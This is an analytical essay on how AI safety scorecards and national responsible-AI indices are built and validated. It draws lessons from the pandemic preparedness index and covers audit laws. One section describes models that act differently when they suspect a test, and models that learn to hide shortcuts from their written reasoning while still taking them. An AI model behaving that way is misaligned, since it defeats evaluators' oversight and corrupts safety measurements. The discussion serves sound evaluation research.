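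The transparency index differs more from the AI Safety Index. For the eight companies in both, Spearman's ρ is 0.79, and the two indexes order five of the 28 pairs of companies differently. Three of these pairs include DeepSeek, which ranks seventh of the eight for safety and fourth for transparency. DeepSeek publishes a good deal about how it builds its models but very little about risk management.

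Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM the highest score of 13 companies, 95. IBM's models do not compete with the most capable ones, and the AI Safety Index leaves the company out. The transparency index also shows that releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness in other respects. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the other eight, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half.

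Participation affects these scores too. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Mistral prepared its own report in 2024 but left the researchers to compile one in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The researchers had also made the indicators stricter, so the fall reflects less cooperation, a harder test and perhaps more secrecy.

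AI Lab Watch, a site run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, judges what companies do to prevent extreme risks from AI. Stelling and colleagues cite its overall scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, which is the order of the AI Safety Index and the reverse of SaferAI's. The category scores vary more. In a July 2025 copy of the site, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave these scores:

| Company | Sharing information on risks | Planning for dangerous capabilities |
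|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 0% |
| xAI | 28% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 26% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind ranks fourth of these five companies in the first category but top in the second, so the company rated best prepared is not the one rated most forthcoming.

These ratings are not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators, evidence that SaferAI collected, and AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. All four ratings also rely heavily on published documents, so they could all place Anthropic ahead partly because it publishes so much. A rating based on inspections inside the companies would be a better check, but none of these publishers has such access.

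### Why Europe's rules did not lift Mistral

The Future of Life Institute calls Mistral's last place for safety "European dissonance", because Mistral is the top AI company in the European Union, which leads on AI safety regulation. Mistral's result contrasts sharply with GIRAI's country ranking.

| Country | GIRAI rank, 2026 | Companies and their places on the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | Mistral (9) |
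| United States | 27 | Anthropic (1), OpenAI (2), Google DeepMind (3), Meta (4), xAI (7) |
| China | 42 | Z.ai (5), Alibaba Cloud (6), DeepSeek (8) |

The apparent rank reversal compares two different kinds of actor. GIRAI scores governments on what they have done, while the AI Safety Index scores individual companies. France would keep its GIRAI rank even if Mistral closed. Inferring Mistral's safety from France's laws would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of drawing conclusions about an individual from facts about its group.

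The inference would be weak because the American companies' scores range from 2.66 to 0.65, most of the gap between first and last place in the whole index, although all of them operate under American law. The sample includes only one European company, which is too few to tell whether European developers generally do worse. Assigning companies to countries is also difficult, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner.

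The AI Act also covers non-European companies that offer their models in the EU, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the same code of practice for general-purpose AI as Mistral. If the law improves safety, it should raise their grades as well as Mistral's, so it gives Mistral no advantage in the ranking.

The Act's duties for these companies took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's power to fine them began only in August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The code also requires companies to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company could do this without publishing anything and still get an F from reviewers who rely on public documents.

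Mistral's low grade is therefore consistent with European rules being strong, and also with their having had little effect so far. To find out which is true, researchers would have to compare the same companies' practices before and after enforcement began, or their practices in Europe with those elsewhere.

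## Do the scores measure safety?

A ranking can stay the same under every change of weights and scaling and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its publisher says it measures. Political scientists have long argued about it because they score things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes several ways to check it, which reduce to four tests.

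| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the indicators cover everything in the definition, and nothing that belongs elsewhere? |
| Agreement | Do different measures of the same thing give similar results? |
| Difference | Does the score differ from measures of other things? |
| Outcomes | Do higher scores go with the results that theory predicts? |

Methodologists call these tests content, convergent, discriminant and nomological validation. A score can pass one and fail another, so Adcock and Collier treat each as one piece of evidence.

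They also separate arguments about a concept from arguments about its measurement. Someone who thinks people exaggerate the risk of human extinction from AI will object to the AI Safety Index's idea of safety, while someone who thinks published policies reveal little about a company's conduct will object to how the index measures safety. The four tests help only with the second objection. They also need a fixed definition of safety, which the index only partly provides because each of its seven reviewers decides which indicators matter most.

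### What the indicators leave out

An index can fail the content test by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure. Adcock and Collier cite scholars who defined democracy as including the vote for all adults but measured only whether men could vote.

GIRAI has a similar gap. Adeleke and colleagues define responsible AI to cover the design, development and use of AI by everyone involved. Their indicators cover governments, civil society and background conditions, but none measures how companies build or test their systems. Their table matching the indicators to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI also shows no indicator for two of the recommendation's policy areas, health and international cooperation. The absence of companies is the bigger problem, since they build most of the systems people worry about.

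The AI Safety Index assesses companies mostly through their procedures. Of its 37 indicators, four are tests of how models behave and a fifth concerns safety incidents. All five are in the current harms domain. If a reviewer weighted that domain's nine indicators equally, the five would make up about 9% of a company's total score. The other indicators mostly cover policies, research, testing programmes and disclosure. These suit a rating of safety practices, which is how the Future of Life Institute describes the index, but a C+ is not equivalent to a car's crash-test result.

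An index can also include indicators that are weak evidence of safety. The institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial behavior, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet half of the ten information sharing indicators are listed under voluntary commitments. The risk assessment domain is stronger in this respect because it considers tests that companies have already run.

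The same evidence can also mean different things in different places. Adcock and Collier describe a study of political participation in five countries that counted campaign work instead of party membership in the United States, where party membership meant something different. A safety rating could similarly treat a Chinese company's legal duty as equivalent to an American company's voluntary promise, but this would require showing that the two protect people about equally well.

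### Agreement between scorecards

National governance indices mostly do badly on the second test. The rank correlation between the Shanghai governance index and GIRAI was −0.10 for eight leading countries. Either one index measures governance poorly or the two measure different things under the same name, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

Company ratings do better, but their publishers share evidence and read many of the same documents, so the ratings would also agree if the publishers had all missed the same problems.

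Two scores can agree closely and both predict outcomes poorly. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation both scored countries on their preparedness for epidemics. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.82 between them. But countries that scored well on either one tended to report slightly more COVID-19 deaths per million people, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.37.

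### Separating safety from capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the third test to safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They use the term for passing off general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first gathered the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, described earlier, to combine them into one score:

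C_i = Σ_j v_j B_ij

Here B_ij is model i's result on test j, v_j is the weight on that test, and C_i is the model's capability score. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark. They did the same with the computing used to train each model, where they could estimate it.

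| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both measure how much people like a model's answers. Developers often treated this as a sign of alignment, meaning how well a system follows its operators' goals. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations that a language model grades. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the public voting site mentioned earlier.

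MT-Bench and Arena both have correlations well above 0.40, the level below which Ren and colleagues counted a correlation as low. The researchers compared these results with 0.675, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests. A fairer comparison may be 0.84, the typical correlation between one capability test and the combined score (the square root of 70.8%). By that standard, MT-Bench looks much like another capability test, while Arena is more distinct.

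A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may be safer in some ways because it misunderstands fewer instructions. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer accidents, but point out that they could also do more harm in the wrong hands. They are mainly concerned with what developers get credit for. If a benchmark score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the rise is poor evidence that the developer has done anything extra for safety. The source of the improvement might not matter to a customer choosing a model, but a rating of companies' safety efforts should take it into account.

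The result also depends on the sample. The 26 models ranged from one with about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to others more than a hundred times larger. If someone repeated the study with leading models whose capability varied half as much, the expected correlation would drop from 0.79 to about 0.54 for MT-Bench and from 0.62 to about 0.37 for Arena, by the range restriction formula given earlier. Arena would then count as having a low correlation even though the benchmark was the same.

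The study is from 2024, and its models are far less capable than today's. The Future of Life Institute has since used Arena's leaderboard, which others had used to measure alignment, to choose which companies are capable enough to grade. The guessing rates described earlier show that some safety-related measures don't track capability, since Google's models did far better on them than a higher-ranked OpenAI model.

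A safety score that partly measures capability can hide a rank reversal. If model A is more capable, model B is safer, and a benchmark's results depend 60% on capability and 40% on safety, the benchmark can still rank A above B.

| | Capability | Actual safety | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 74 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 68 |

Model A comes first on both the capability ranking and the supposed safety ranking. A reader would wrongly conclude that the more capable model was also the safer one. Agreement between safety and capability rankings therefore needs as much explaining as disagreement does.

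The AI Safety Index seems to measure something other than capability. For the five companies compared in July 2025, the rank correlation between their safety rankings and their models' capability scores was about −0.36. Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but a rating that simply followed capability would produce a positive correlation.

National indices look worse. Across 133 countries, Oxford's readiness index and GIRAI, an index of responsibility, have a correlation of 0.87. That is higher than the 0.815 Ren and colleagues cite between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure similar skills. The correlation is weak only among the leaders, at 0.11 for Oxford's top 30.

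### What happened to the pandemic index

The fourth test is the hardest to apply to AI, because nobody has a reliable count of the harm AI does in each country or at each company. The closest precedent is the Global Health Security Index. In October 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic began, its publishers used public information to score 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

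In the first results, countries rated as better prepared tended to perform worse. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and testing up to 15 May 2020, and found a rank correlation of −0.41 between preparedness and performance. The United States came 32nd for performance and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, 35th in the world for preparedness, came first.

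Those rankings relied on poor data. Norway's recorded recovery rate was 0.39%, surely because the country recorded few recoveries, and New Zealand's was an impossible 124%. The comparison also covered only the first few months. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and the United Kingdom, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early on, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's publishers would have expected.

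Another reason better-prepared countries looked worse is that they recorded a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries recorded about 75% of these deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If both groups had the same true death rate, the high-income countries would have reported a rate about eight times as high.

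Age mattered too, since the disease killed mostly older people, and well-prepared countries tend to have older populations. An earlier study, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with both problems. The researchers used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and divided them by the number that each country's age structure would predict:

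ratio = excess deaths / Σ u_i p_i

Here u_i is the COVID-19 death rate for age group i in the United States, and p_i is the number of people of that age in the country being measured. Suppose Corland and Vessia each have a million people. Corland has an older population and would have 2,400 deaths at American rates, while Vessia would have 975. If Corland has 1,920 excess deaths and Vessia has 1,170, Corland has the higher toll, but its ratio of excess to expected deaths is 0.8, compared with 1.2 for Vessia.

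Across 183 countries, this adjustment changed the correlation between preparedness and mortality from +0.11 to −0.39. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) also concludes that the early paradox was largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

The 2023 study only partly restores the case for the index. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in mortality. The study did not get the same result with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of its authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which covered 177 countries, also adjusted for age and under-reporting. It found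 no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It found stronger links with trust and low corruption. It estimated that, if the link with trust is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have cut infections by about 40%.

Both teams used death estimates from the same research institute, so much of the disagreement probably comes from their methods. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for more background factors, including smoking, body weight and air pollution. Adjusting for too few factors attributes the effects of a country's wealth and general health to preparedness, while adjusting for too many can hide benefits that good preparation helped to produce.

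The index's separate parts suggest what it was really measuring. The 2023 study reports these correlations with the adjusted mortality ratio:

| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Practising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

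The general quality of a country's government predicted its death toll much better than its preparations for epidemics did. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covered 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately.

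How well the score predicted deaths also depended on geography. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson analysed island and non-island countries separately. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000, even after they controlled for income and corruption. For islands, the score predicted nothing useful, probably because closing the border worked regardless of a country's other preparations.

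The pandemic index therefore seems to have been a moderate guide to which countries would cope, mainly because it picked up general state capacity. It was a weak guide to the order of similar countries, the comparison usually made in headlines about AI rankings. An AI index built from policies and institutions could easily have the same weakness. Anyone who tested the pandemic index only in mid-2020 would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so an early test of AI indices would deserve similar caution.

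GIRAI doesn't measure whether policies work. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't measure AI's real-world effects on human rights, democratic governance or society. Nobody else seems to have compared its scores with those effects. High-scoring countries may well protect people better, but the index alone can't show that they do.

### Counting incidents

The obvious outcome to use for companies is the number of safety incidents. But the number that the public hears about depends on more than safety:

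reported incidents = N × d × p

The number of incidents reported publicly is N × d × p, where N is the number that occur, d is the share that someone detects, and p is the share of detected incidents that become public. Suppose one company has 100 incidents, detects 60% of them and publishes 80% of those, so it reports 48. Another has 400 incidents, detects 10% and publishes 20% of those, so it reports 8. The second company had four times as many incidents but looks safer because it reported one-sixth as many. Comparing reported counts also made well-prepared countries look bad early in the pandemic.

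Suppose a developer searches its own records and finds that its models acted on other organisations' websites in ways nobody intended. If it publishes what it found, a simple count of reported incidents will rank it below any company that had similar incidents but never looked for them.

Publishing the report wouldn't prove that the developer was safer than its rivals, because the incidents would still have happened and its monitoring might have taken months to catch them. Nobody could use the report to rank the developer against its rivals without knowing how hard they had looked for incidents.

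Evidence of harm that outsiders discover, such as through lawsuits and press investigations, depends less on a company's openness. But it is biased against popular products and famous companies, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will produce more complaints than an obscure one with the same rate of harm, and journalists pay more attention to well-known companies. The Future of Life Institute's new incident indicator partly avoids this problem because its reviewers also judge how companies respond to harm, though they still rely on incidents that became public.

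National indices have the same difficulty with government misuse of AI. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of misuse may be harder to find where civil society is weak or the state restricts information. GIRAI may therefore penalize misuse more heavily in countries where people are free to expose it.

### Models that suspect a test

Testing models directly avoids waiting for incidents, but only if the models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Some models write during a test that they suspect they are being tested.

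A model that suspects a test may not act any differently. But if it does, the test result will be misleading. Let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, b₁ its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and b₂ its rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is:

m = s b₁ + (1 − s) b₂

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of evaluation cases, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of about 2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary use, the real rate will be about 18%. Another model with the same two tendencies that suspected a test in only 30% of evaluation cases would score about 14%. Evaluators would rank the first model as much safer, although it was only better at noticing tests. If more capable models notice tests more often, safety results will again partly measure capability.

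One way to look for this problem is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But training can make that evidence less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. Suppose that before the penalty the model openly discusses shortcuts in 30% of tasks and takes them without comment in another 10%, and that afterwards it discusses them in 10% and takes them without comment in 28%.

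A scorecard that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would show a two-thirds drop, even though the model would still be taking shortcuts in 38% of tasks, compared with 40% before. Evaluators would also be less able to see what the model was doing.

Company ratings could create a similar incentive. If a publisher deducted points for every incident a company disclosed, the easiest way for the company to improve its rating would be to disclose less. The number of reported incidents would fall, and outsiders could not tell whether companies had become safer or were just reporting fewer incidents.

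## What a valid safety scorecard would need

The weaknesses of existing scorecards suggest seven requirements for a better one. No publisher meets all of them, but each requirement has at least a partial precedent.

| Requirement | What it fixes | Main cost | Partial precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined harm and unit of assessment | Indices that share a name but measure different things | Some serious harms fall outside the score | Definitions in American state laws |
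| Separate scores for commitments, implementation and outcomes | Promises that pass for safety | Little evidence on outcomes | Domains of the AI Safety Index |
| Floors | A grave failure offset by good results elsewhere | Small errors matter near the floor | Car safety ratings |
| Published weights, grades and rank intervals | Close rankings that nobody can check | Reviewers may be less frank | GIRAI, except for individual judgements |
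| Evidence checked by outsiders | Reliance on what companies disclose | Money, access and security risks | Illinois's audits, from 2028 |
| A test against capability | Credit for building a stronger model | Needs scores for many developers | The safetywashing study |
| A later check against outcomes | Scores that predict nothing | Years of waiting | Studies of the pandemic index |

### Defining the harm and the actor

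Illinois's AI safety law, passed in July 2026, shows how specific a definition can be. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

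A score built on this definition would exclude the sexual images that people made with xAI's chatbot and the suicides attributed to chatbots in lawsuits. Those harms need a separate score, because a definition broad enough to cover everything would make the result hard to interpret.

The publisher also has to choose between rating companies and rating models. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos system, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and later released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. A single company grade can't describe the protections on both. Rating each model would be more precise, but it would take much more work, and the ratings would go out of date whenever a company released a new model.

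### Promises, practice and results

The Future of Life Institute already separates much of the evidence. Its safety frameworks domain covers published policies, its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have run, and its current harms domain is meant to cover demonstrated outcomes. The index then averages these with its other three domains. GIRAI similarly scores policy documents and government initiatives separately before adding them together. Both publishers could report these parts separately with little extra work.

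An implementation score needs a fixed list of practices. If it only measured the share of its promises a company kept, the company could raise it by promising less. A company that keeps six of ten promises scores 60%, but if it deletes three of the four it broke, its score rises to 86% without it doing anything new. This worry is realistic because the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if they approached dangerous thresholds.

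A valid scorecard would have the least data on outcomes. The current harms domain relies heavily on benchmarks, which measure how models behave in tests, and the institute acknowledges that the domain probably understates real harm. Leaving an outcome score blank would be better than basing it on test results.

### Floors and margins of error

A floor is a minimum that an actor must reach in one area, however well it does elsewhere. Euro NCAP, which tests the safety of new cars in Europe, requires a minimum score in each of several areas before a car can earn five stars. Good automatic braking therefore can't make up for poor protection in a crash. GIRAI's deduction for misuse is much weaker, because a country can offset it with new policies.

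Which companies pass depends heavily on where the floor is set. If the AI Safety Index required at least a D for existential safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass and the other six companies would fail. A floor of D+ would also exclude Google DeepMind, and C- would exclude all nine. One reviewer's grade could decide whether a company passed. To make that less likely, a publisher could fail a company only if its whole range of plausible scores fell below the floor.

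The Future of Life Institute could calculate such a range from its reviewers' confidential grades by leaving out one reviewer at a time. It could then publish only each company's best and worst rank, which would show readers which ranks stay the same whichever reviewer is left out, without revealing anyone's grades.

### Testing the score

A publisher can check whether a safety score is a proxy for capability by correlating the two, as Ren and colleagues did for benchmarks. Nine companies are too few for this check, because a rank correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Scores from model tests are easier to check because there are dozens of models. Checking scores for company policies, such as those on whistleblowing, would require rating many smaller developers too.

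To check the score against outcomes, the publisher should say in advance which outcomes a higher score ought to predict, and then leave the old scores unchanged. Otherwise it could always find some outcome that matched the scores.

New laws will produce some of the necessary data, but outsiders may not be able to use it. The Illinois General Assembly's earlier text requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the state's annual report gives only anonymised totals, which researchers couldn't use to compare companies. State officials could run the comparison themselves and publish the correlation.

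Serious incidents are also rare, which makes any comparison noisy. If one company averaged one incident a year and another averaged two, and incidents occurred independently, the safer company would still have more incidents in about 18% of years and the same number in another 21%. A useful check would need several years of data, or would need to count more frequent events, such as serious flaws that outside testers find.

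### Safety relative to danger

The AI Safety Index applies the same absolute standards to every company, regardless of size or location. Its formula doesn't adjust for how dangerous a company's models are, though individual reviewers could take that into account.

An example with two invented companies shows how much an adjustment could matter. Hazard here means the harm a company's systems could do without safeguards. Hazard and safeguards are each scored from 0 to 100, and a company needs a safeguards score equal to its hazard score.

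| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 90 | 40 |
| Safeguards | 70 | 50 |
| Safeguards minus hazard | −20 | +10 |

Company A scores 20 points higher than Company B on safeguards but falls 20 points short of what its own systems require, while Company B exceeds its requirement by 10. A customer looking for good safety practices to copy might learn more from A. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first should also choose A, because of its shortfall.

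The result depends on k, the amount of protection each point of hazard requires. A's margin is 70 − 90k and B's is 50 − 40k. The margins are equal when k is 0.4, and B leads at any higher value. Both companies meet the standard until k reaches about 0.78, above which A falls short. Choosing k means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which data can't settle.

Subtraction is also only one way to compare the two scores. If the safeguards score is the percentage of potential harm that safeguards prevent, the harm left over is:

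remaining harm = hazard × (1 − safeguards/100)

Company A leaves 27 points of harm and B leaves 20, so B still looks safer. But if A raised its safeguards to 80, the two formulas would give opposite rankings, because A would leave 18 points of harm, less than B, but still fall 10 short under the subtraction rule.

The simplest measure of hazard is the computing power used to train a model. Illinois's bill sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but better training methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less of it.

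Tests of dangerous capabilities are more direct. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people access to a model and compare them with people who don't have it. If 30% of novices complete a step towards a weapon with the model and 10% complete it without the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Cost matters too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos could in some cases write working software attacks for under $50 per run.

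A full measure would also include exposure: how many people can use a model, how much it can do unsupervised, and whether anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Open-weight models might therefore be more hazardous than their capability suggests. Cyber and biological hazards need separate comparisons, because strong protection against one doesn't protect against the other.

A company would benefit from a low hazard score, so it would have a reason to test its models half-heartedly. Outsiders should therefore run or check the tests, and the scorecard's publisher should use the high end of the hazard estimate when the results are uncertain.

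This approach rewards companies for building little. A company with a hazard of 5 and safeguards of 10 would have a margin of +5 and outrank Company A, though it does almost no safety work. That ranking is correct about present danger but badly misleading about which company could be trusted with a more powerful system. If Company B built a system with a hazard of 90 and kept its current safeguards, it would fall 40 points short, twice as far as Company A.

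Frontier developers could argue that their safety research helps everyone, or that less careful rivals would take their place if they held back. A company's own safety margin doesn't include either effect. But an absolute score is biased toward the largest developers, which can afford the most safety staff and can outscore smaller rivals even as their systems become more dangerous.

A scorecard could reduce the problem by rating every positive margin "sufficient", so that companies gain nothing from a larger margin. It should also show hazard and safeguards next to the margin, and compare safety practices only among companies with similar hazards.

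Hazard would also complicate the test against capability. If hazard matched capability exactly, and hazard and safeguards were equally spread, the correlation between the margin and capability would be:

−√((1 − r)/2)

Here r is the correlation between safeguards and capability. When r is 0.5, the margin's correlation with capability is −0.5, so the margin would look independent of capability, or even opposed to it, purely because of the subtraction. A publisher should therefore test how the safeguards score correlates with capability before subtracting hazard.

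Some companies already tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set levels of protection modelled on those of biological laboratories. In May 2025 the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability and while developing one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind has similar thresholds.

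New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act builds on the same idea. *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires large developers to publish how they define capability thresholds and how they apply protections based on the results.

These precedents use steps instead of subtracting safeguards from hazard, so they don't have to assume that the two share a natural scale. Their weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute wants measurable thresholds, and criticises xAI for having no procedure that connects a breach of its thresholds to release decisions. A scorecard would need common thresholds, because otherwise a company could reduce its apparent shortfall by changing what it counts as dangerous.

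The same adjustment could apply to countries. GIRAI's criteria call for much the same rules in Norway as in the United States, where companies build many of the most powerful models. If the index required stronger safeguards from countries that produce more dangerous systems, the United States would probably rank lower than 27th.

### Who checks the evidence

Outside checks on AI developers are becoming more common, but few are compulsory yet. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, compares the three American state laws. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the deadlines that six companies agreed on with the White House in December.

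| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to fine companies under the AI Act itself since August | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No audit; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No audit; similar disclosure |
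| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

Under the EU code, a company can skip independent evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, but companies that don't sign must still comply.

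In the United States, lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates also wanted the California and New York laws to require audits, but the final versions left them out. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Mandatory disclosure may be good policy, but it mostly gives scorecards more of what they already have, which is companies' accounts of themselves.

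New York is still building its capacity to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*), and large developers must register by 1 January.

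Illinois's audits will provide stronger evidence, but they mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and the law's rules about frameworks. A company whose framework promises little could pass. The best framework scored only 34% on SaferAI's rating, so passing an audit wouldn't show that a framework was good enough.

Readers will also see only part of each audit, because developers can redact trade secrets and security details before publishing the report. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would let the attorney general read the full report. Verifiers would also check whether a company's redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched their findings. The check on public statements would be especially useful to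 scorecards, which rely heavily on them.

Auditors also need to be independent. The earlier Illinois text bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. From 2029, the New York bill would limit the choice to state-accredited verifiers. Scorecards can help by reporting such ties. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies about their financial and governance links with each outside evaluator.

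It isn't clear that enough qualified auditors exist. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, said small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to the radio station My Rewind 93.5, but lawmakers still moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed its procedures, but judging whether a test of a model was any good takes different skills.

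The White House deadlines come sooner but are less demanding. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord, signed in September, is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the January date. According to the White House, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), the controls should ensure models do not access systems "in unexpected ways".

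Stan notes that the audits have no completion deadline. A scorecard should therefore count hiring an auditor as a step in implementation, and wait for the findings before treating a company's claims as verified.

The accord also covers only five of the nine developers on the AI Safety Index, counting xAI, which SpaceX owns. The other four are Chinese or French. If auditors produce good evidence only about American companies, differences in scores may again reflect differences in evidence. State laws could narrow the gap in evidence, since Illinois's law also applies to large foreign developers that offer frontier models in the state.

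### One grade or several

Critics of a single score would publish separate results for each part, with no overall rank. The World Bank took this approach with Business Ready, after the manipulation of Doing Business showed how much pressure a prestigious rank can attract. Adeleke and colleagues also say that GIRAI is meant to document countries' strengths and weaknesses as well as rank them, although most governments and newspapers will mainly notice the rank.

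Defenders of a single grade value the attention it attracts. Doing Business changed governments' behaviour, and a table of 37 indicators would probably not have the same effect.

But attention doesn't always improve results. Los Angeles County began posting letter grades in restaurant windows in 1998. In a 2003 study, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They attributed the apparent benefit largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades appeared.

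The record for AI companies is mixed too. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and its score rose, but the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the law may have influenced them more than the grades did. The leading companies weakened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them. They might have weakened them further without the index, but nobody has a comparison that would show this.

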